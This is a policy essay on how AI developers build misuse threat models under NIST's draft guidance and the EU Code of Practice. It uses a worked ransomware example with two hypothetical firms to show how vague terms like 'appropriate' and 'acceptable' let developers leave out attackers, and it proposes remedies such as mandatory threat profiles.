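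By contrast, the US centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, adds that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether the findings had changed.

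Independent auditors with security clearances could check secret threat models without publishing them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. Nothing in that announcement suggests the auditors will see the government's classified information.

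Small and foreign developers may get much less help. The companies named in the US agreements are among the largest, and an agency with few staff has good reason to start with them. Anthropic planned to share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build something similar with the NNSA. But a small company may not have the staff to do so, and the NNSA may not be willing to work with a foreign one.

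NIST suggests that developers with few resources compare their model with a proxy model that has already been through laboratory studies. A developer can do this without classified knowledge if someone publishes the proxy's results, but it has nothing to compare its model with if the government keeps them secret.

The agencies may also lack the staff for this work. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and has no permanent director. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. TRAINS helps because the other agencies bring their own experts, but those experts have other duties. La Nación reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies rarely ask for their examiners to be better funded, so the request suggests that at least one developer finds the tests useful.

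Finally, a government may tell a developer the result of a classified test without explaining it. If the model fails a biology test, the developer could block nearly all questions about biology, which would hurt thousands of honest researchers. Or it could make small changes and resubmit the model until it passes. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each time by luck, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

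A reassuring assessment is also hard to use without the reasons behind it. In December 2026 the White House and the companies in the accord repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The companies may know the reasons, but a bank that relies on encryption can't tell from this sentence whether the government means that the attacks are too expensive, only a few systems are vulnerable, or the danger is a year away.

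The nuclear classifier shows that agencies can share useful knowledge without revealing everything, because the NNSA wrote its warning signs for Anthropic to use. Agencies could do the same with test results. For the biology test, they could tell the company which kind of attacker the model would help, roughly at what stage, and how serious the harm could be, while leaving out the technical steps. The company could then restrict a narrow set of answers for unverified users without affecting most researchers.

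## How much do the vague terms leave to the developer?

Even when a government agency tells a developer more about real attackers, the developer still has to decide which of them to include in its threat model and how much risk from them to accept. The official texts mostly leave such decisions to the developer by using words like "appropriate", "adequate" and "acceptable". These words leave different decisions open, and some of those decisions change the result much more than others.

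### Four decisions

| What the developer decides | Wording | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Which threats to include | "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" | EU Code, Measure 2.2 |
| | "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | EU AI Act, Article 9 |
| | tests on "tasks relevant to assessing misuse risk" | NIST, Practice 4.1 |
| How much detail to give | profiles "judged to have adequate coverage" | NIST, Practice 1.2 |
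| | reporting "proportionate to the systemic risks" | EU Code, recitals |
| Which method to use | "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" | EU Code, Measure 3.3 |
| | "consider" | NIST, throughout |
| How much risk to accept | "acceptable" | EU Code, Measure 4.1 |
| | "organizational risk tolerances" | NIST, Practice 2.1 |

The freedom a vague term leaves also depends on who decides whether the developer has met it. NIST says developers can meet its objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risks, so a developer meets this wording if it sincerely thinks its approach is appropriate. The European Commission's chapter defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. This definition is imprecise, but someone other than the developer can apply it. The AI Office could conclude that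 scenarios which omit most of the expected harm aren't suitable for assessing the risk, even if the developer thinks they are.

A requirement for "proportionate" analysis is circular, because the amount of detail depends on the size of the risk, which the developer learns by doing the analysis. A company that underestimates the risk at the start can justify a short analysis, which is unlikely to correct the mistake.

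NIST's wording is firmer on describing threats than on release decisions, where the description might delay a product. None of its four recommendations for writing threat profiles begins with "consider". Developers are to "identify" the actors and tasks and "use" real data, case studies or expert opinions. But in the practice on risk assessment, they only "consider" how many malicious actors there may be. In the practice on release decisions, three of the four recommendations begin with "consider", including the one on leaving a margin of safety. A developer can follow that recommendation by considering a margin of safety and deciding against it.

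The EU's definition of "state of the art" goes beyond what competitors do, but it still lets developers choose a method when researchers disagree about which is best, as they do for misuse threat models.

NIST's glossary doesn't define "risk tolerance". The draft says only that tolerances may reflect legal obligations and may change, for example when a model's expected benefits increase. It doesn't say whose benefits count. Accepting more risk for a more useful product is reasonable if the people who benefit are also the people at risk, but with ransomware, hospital patients are harmed while the model's benefits go to the developer's customers.

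### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have built models with identical hacking abilities. Both follow NIST's draft and start from the same baseline, a kind of ransomware attack that costs its victims $100 million a year.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Gangs that are active today | The same gangs, and beginners who couldn't attack without help |
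| Why the coverage is adequate | These gangs cause nearly all current losses | The profiles cover current losses and attacks the model could make possible |
| Effect of the model | More attacks per gang | More attacks per gang, a higher success rate and 50% more attackers |
| Tests | Time saved for an experienced hacker | The same, plus success rates and a trial with beginners |
| Added harm | 0.25 times the baseline | 1.25 times the baseline |

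By the arithmetic in the earlier section on risk estimates, Alder reports $25 million a year in added harm and Birch reports $125 million.

Alder used only one of the three ways NIST describes for a model to increase attacks (automation, attainment and accessibility), but it could defend that choice. NIST offers the three as one example of how to model the risk, and says there is "not yet consensus on a single best approach". NIST's own worked calculation covers only automation, so Alder could say it copied the official example. Alder could also write that it considered new attackers and expected few. This is contrary to the spirit of the draft, but nobody has the authority to reject the assessment.

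The later steps are unlikely to correct the omission. Alder never tests for misuse by beginners, because none of its profiles includes one and its red team imitates an experienced gang. It might notice beginners only once they start attacking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposes a new practice in which developers would study which misuse escaped detection and why their safeguards failed, update their methods, and share what they learned. This would give Alder a good chance to discover its mistake, but only after some victims had been harmed.

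Suppose each company accepts added harm of at most 0.5 times the baseline. Alder can release its model immediately, but Birch has to add safeguards. Identity checks cut the number of new attackers from 50 to 10 for every 100 existing ones, which lowers total harm to 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.65 times the baseline. The added harm is still too high at 0.65, so Birch also blocks the techniques that raised the success rate. Total harm falls to 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.375 times the baseline, or 0.375 in added harm, and Birch can release its model. Birch has paid for two safeguards and annoyed some honest customers, while the beginners it turned away can use Alder's model, which has neither safeguard.

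An open-ended tolerance can also cancel the effect of a good threat model. If Birch had decided to accept 1.5 times the baseline, it could have released its model with no safeguards.

In this example, the choice of threats matters much more than disagreement over measurement. If Alder and Birch had both looked only at automation but disagreed about whether the model saves 10% or 20% of an attacker's time, their estimates would have been 0.11 and 0.25. The gap between their actual estimates is about seven times as large.

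### Would the EU Code narrow the gap?

Alder would find it harder to ignore beginners under the Code. In the European Commission's chapter, the risk of cyber offence "includes" significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. The glossary defines "including", and grammatical variations of it, as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Alder would therefore have to examine whether its model brings in new attackers. Higher success rates fit less obviously, but they presumably count as greater impact.

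Alder still has some room to interpret "significantly" and to choose an "appropriate" number of scenarios. Suppose it accepts Birch's figure for success rates but predicts 5 new attackers for every 100 existing ones, where Birch predicts 50. Alder's total is then 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.05 = 1.575 times the baseline, so its added harm is 0.575. Birch's estimate of added harm is now about twice Alder's, instead of five times. Alder's figure is also over the limit of 0.5, so it needs at least one safeguard. Even a low estimate of new attackers can therefore change the decision, and a developer that leaves them out would not discover this.

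Under the European Commission's chapter of the Code, Alder also has to submit its report to the AI Office and keep a record of the key decisions in its assessment, which the Office can request. Because the Office would have both companies' reports, it could ask why one expects ten times as many new attackers as the other, and insist on an answer.

But the AI Office would have to look closely, because both companies may express their estimates in words and both could choose "moderate". The difference would then show only in the description of the risk modelling, which Alder might keep short on the grounds that its risk is low. The Code would probably narrow the gap a good deal if the AI Office compares companies' assumptions, but much less if it only checks that each report has the required parts.

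### How specific are companies' published frameworks?

Companies use the freedom that the official texts give them. The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They examined the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for every score.

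Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including tolerances and thresholds | 17% | 39% |
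| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as oversight and audit | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The typical company could therefore triple its score without inventing new practices. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 39%, which suggests that part of the difficulty is scientific. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow from other industries and where immature science is a poor reason for not stating who can stop a release.

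All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. The official texts use the same words, so a company can answer a government's request to keep severe risks acceptable by repeating its wording, without either side specifying an attacker. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

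There are good reasons to treat the exact scores with caution. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored published commitments, which may differ from what companies do. They also acknowledge that they looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark is a risk management framework by Campos and others, and Campos is also one of the reviewers. A company could reasonably prefer a different benchmark, but it would have more trouble explaining why it hasn't done what its competitors already do.

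*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that companies' thresholds often don't specify whether the model's user is a novice or an expert. As the hospital ransomware gang showed, a model too unreliable to guide a beginner can still help an expert, so a company with such a threshold could truthfully report that its model crosses it or that it doesn't, depending on which user the company assumes. The paper warns that companies may underestimate the risk if they don't properly account for experts.

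*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, reviewed how major developers describe the attackers they worry about. It concluded that risk management before release "routinely leaves threat actor assumptions implicit, inconsistently specified, or ungrounded". One of the more specific statements it quotes is Anthropic's admission that it couldn't confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An outside expert can at least dispute that statement, for instance by asking what such a programme already has and where it is stuck.

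These findings fit the Future of Life Institute's earlier ones about Meta and xAI. But none of this work shows that vague official wording caused the vague frameworks. Companies might be just as evasive under stricter wording if nobody checked their answers.

### Do the reasons for discretion justify it?

The best argument for discretion is that nobody yet knows the right method. Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in their own names, argue both sides in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*. They criticised the draft for giving no guidance on how to estimate risk, and wanted suggestions on who should make the estimates, whether to use numbers or words, and how to combine different people's answers. They also asked NIST to define "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance", which the draft seemed to use interchangeably.

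But Schuett and colleagues also wanted NIST to soften its advice on setting risk thresholds, because there was no established best practice. They argued that risk estimates were too unreliable to determine whether a company releases a model, and that companies should mainly use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, which they can test more reliably.

All this supports letting developers choose their method, but not letting them leave out a threat. Neither Alder nor Birch knows how many beginners would start attacking. An honest answer might be a range, say from no new attackers to 100 for every 100 existing ones. With Birch's other figures, the added harm would be between 0.5 and 2 times the baseline. By leaving beginners out, Alder has effectively assumed zero new attackers, the bottom of the range, without having to defend that assumption.

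Developers also differ. Schuett and colleagues estimated that companies and researchers had already released at least 180 models that met the size and training conditions in Executive Order 14110's definition, and thought few if any of them posed serious risks. Detailed threat profiles for all 180 would waste a lot of effort, so Schuett and colleagues suggested fewer and less detailed profiles for models trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This is a convincing reason to treat different models differently, but it doesn't justify treating Alder and Birch differently, because they have the same model.

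The argument from secrecy is weaker. Some details of an attack are too dangerous to publish, which is a reason to limit who reads the threat model, as NIST's draft already allows, but not to limit what the developer writes in it.

Rapid change is a better reason for vague terms, because any fixed list of threats will become outdated. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted NIST to add AI agents to its list of challenges, partly because agents make it harder to connect an outcome with the intentions of the person who deployed them. A list from a few years ago might have missed this. Still, governments could keep a list current by revising it every year.

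The most obvious argument against discretion is that outsiders can't compare results. Alder's and Birch's models are identical, and Birch's total is worse because Birch tested more thoroughly. But an insurer or a regulator that saw only the two totals would conclude that Alder's model is safer. A company that expects this reaction has a reason not to run the trial with beginners.

Discretion also lets developers judge themselves. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) recommends that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Otherwise, a company whose model scores 60% on a test of dangerous capabilities may find reasons to set the limit at 65%. The company may also have nobody whose job is to object. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score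 for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Some companies may have such people without mentioning them in their frameworks, but outsiders can't assume that they do.

Competition makes both problems worse. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, and that several measured their risk relative to competitors. If Birch sees that Alder has released the same model without a beginner trial, Birch will be tempted to skip the trial next time.

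The Institute for Security and Technology is more optimistic about companies' incentives. It argues that good risk management attracts customers, staff and investors. It cites the consulting firm Bain, which reported that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI had twice the profit impact from their AI work as those without one. This is weak evidence that threat modelling in particular is profitable, because well-run companies may be better at both responsible AI and making money, and because most of the people a better threat model protects are not the developer's customers.

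On balance, developers should have considerable freedom to choose their methods and what they publish. The case for letting them leave out a major group of attackers without saying so is much weaker, because none of the four arguments really supports it.

### Which remedies would help?

The easiest remedy is to require developers to justify what they leave out. NIST already asks how a developer judged its coverage adequate. It could also ask for a list of the threats the developer rejected, the evidence for each rejection, and what would change the developer's mind. Alder might then have to write that it left out beginners because only 1 of 40 volunteers completed the attack with the model's help. Readers could ask whether 40 volunteers were enough and how long they had. If Alder wrote only "we expect few new attackers", readers would see that it had given no evidence.

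This works only if someone reads the reasons. The Center for AI Policy asked NIST to clarify which documents developers should share beyond their public reports, and a list of rejected threats would be a good one to submit confidentially. The European Commission's chapter similarly requires a company that updates its framework or its report on a model to include a changelog explaining what changed and why. The changelog would help the AI Office tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment, which Stelling and colleagues found hard to do from outside.

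A mandatory minimum set of threat profiles would deal with Alder's omission more directly. NIST has already written three short profiles of non-state actors for chemical and biological misuse, "to facilitate more consistent assessment across organizations", but developers are free to ignore them. For cyber misuse, a minimum set could start with these:

- a beginner with an ordinary account and a few weeks to spare;
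- a criminal gang that has one expert and not enough of her time;
- a skilled group attacking a target that watches its network closely.

Each developer would have to assess every profile or explain why it doesn't apply. Alder could no longer overlook beginners, though it could still argue that there would be few of them.

A mandatory minimum list of threats could lead developers to look only for the threats on it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies already concentrate on predefined categories of risk, and that most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown ones. Any rule that mandates a list should therefore also require an open-ended search for other threats. For example, developers could let experts experiment with the model before it is finished, as NIST already suggests.

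A shared template would make the profiles easier to compare. Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Developers would fill these in before they run their tests, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before they see a trial's results. That would stop a company from deciding afterwards that a worrying result came from an unrealistically skilled tester. This is especially valuable for models with published weights, because the developer can't withdraw them.

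The template would record the hospital ransomware gang's size, skills and tools, but none of Zhang's attributes covers the gang's motive or the number of similar gangs. Alder could fill in the template perfectly for existing gangs and still report 0.25 times the baseline. A template for estimating risk would need at least two more entries, one for motive and one for the number of similar actors with and without the model.

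Outside audits are the most expensive of these remedies, and their value depends on what the auditor has to check. Alder's threat model could pass a compliance audit like the one Illinois will require. To go further, the auditor would need permission to ask whether the framework covers the right threats. Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models write a safety case before release, which would give the auditor a useful basis for that question. Alder's safety case would need to claim that its model won't attract many new attackers, and the auditor could ask for the evidence. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may still pick a lenient one.

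The best first step is probably a short list of mandatory profiles, with the developer giving reasons for any it considers irrelevant. This would cost little compared with training an advanced model and give auditors something definite to check later. Alder and Birch might still disagree about whether to expect 5 new attackers or 50, but a regulator could see where they disagreed and ask for a better trial.

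Better profiles wouldn't settle how much added harm is too much. The Center for AI Policy's proposal would stop a company from moving its limit after seeing the results, but the company could still set a high limit at the start. If Alder accepts 0.5 times the baseline and Birch accepts 1.5, both can follow every procedure described here and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Only a common limit would prevent that, and neither NIST nor the EU has set one.
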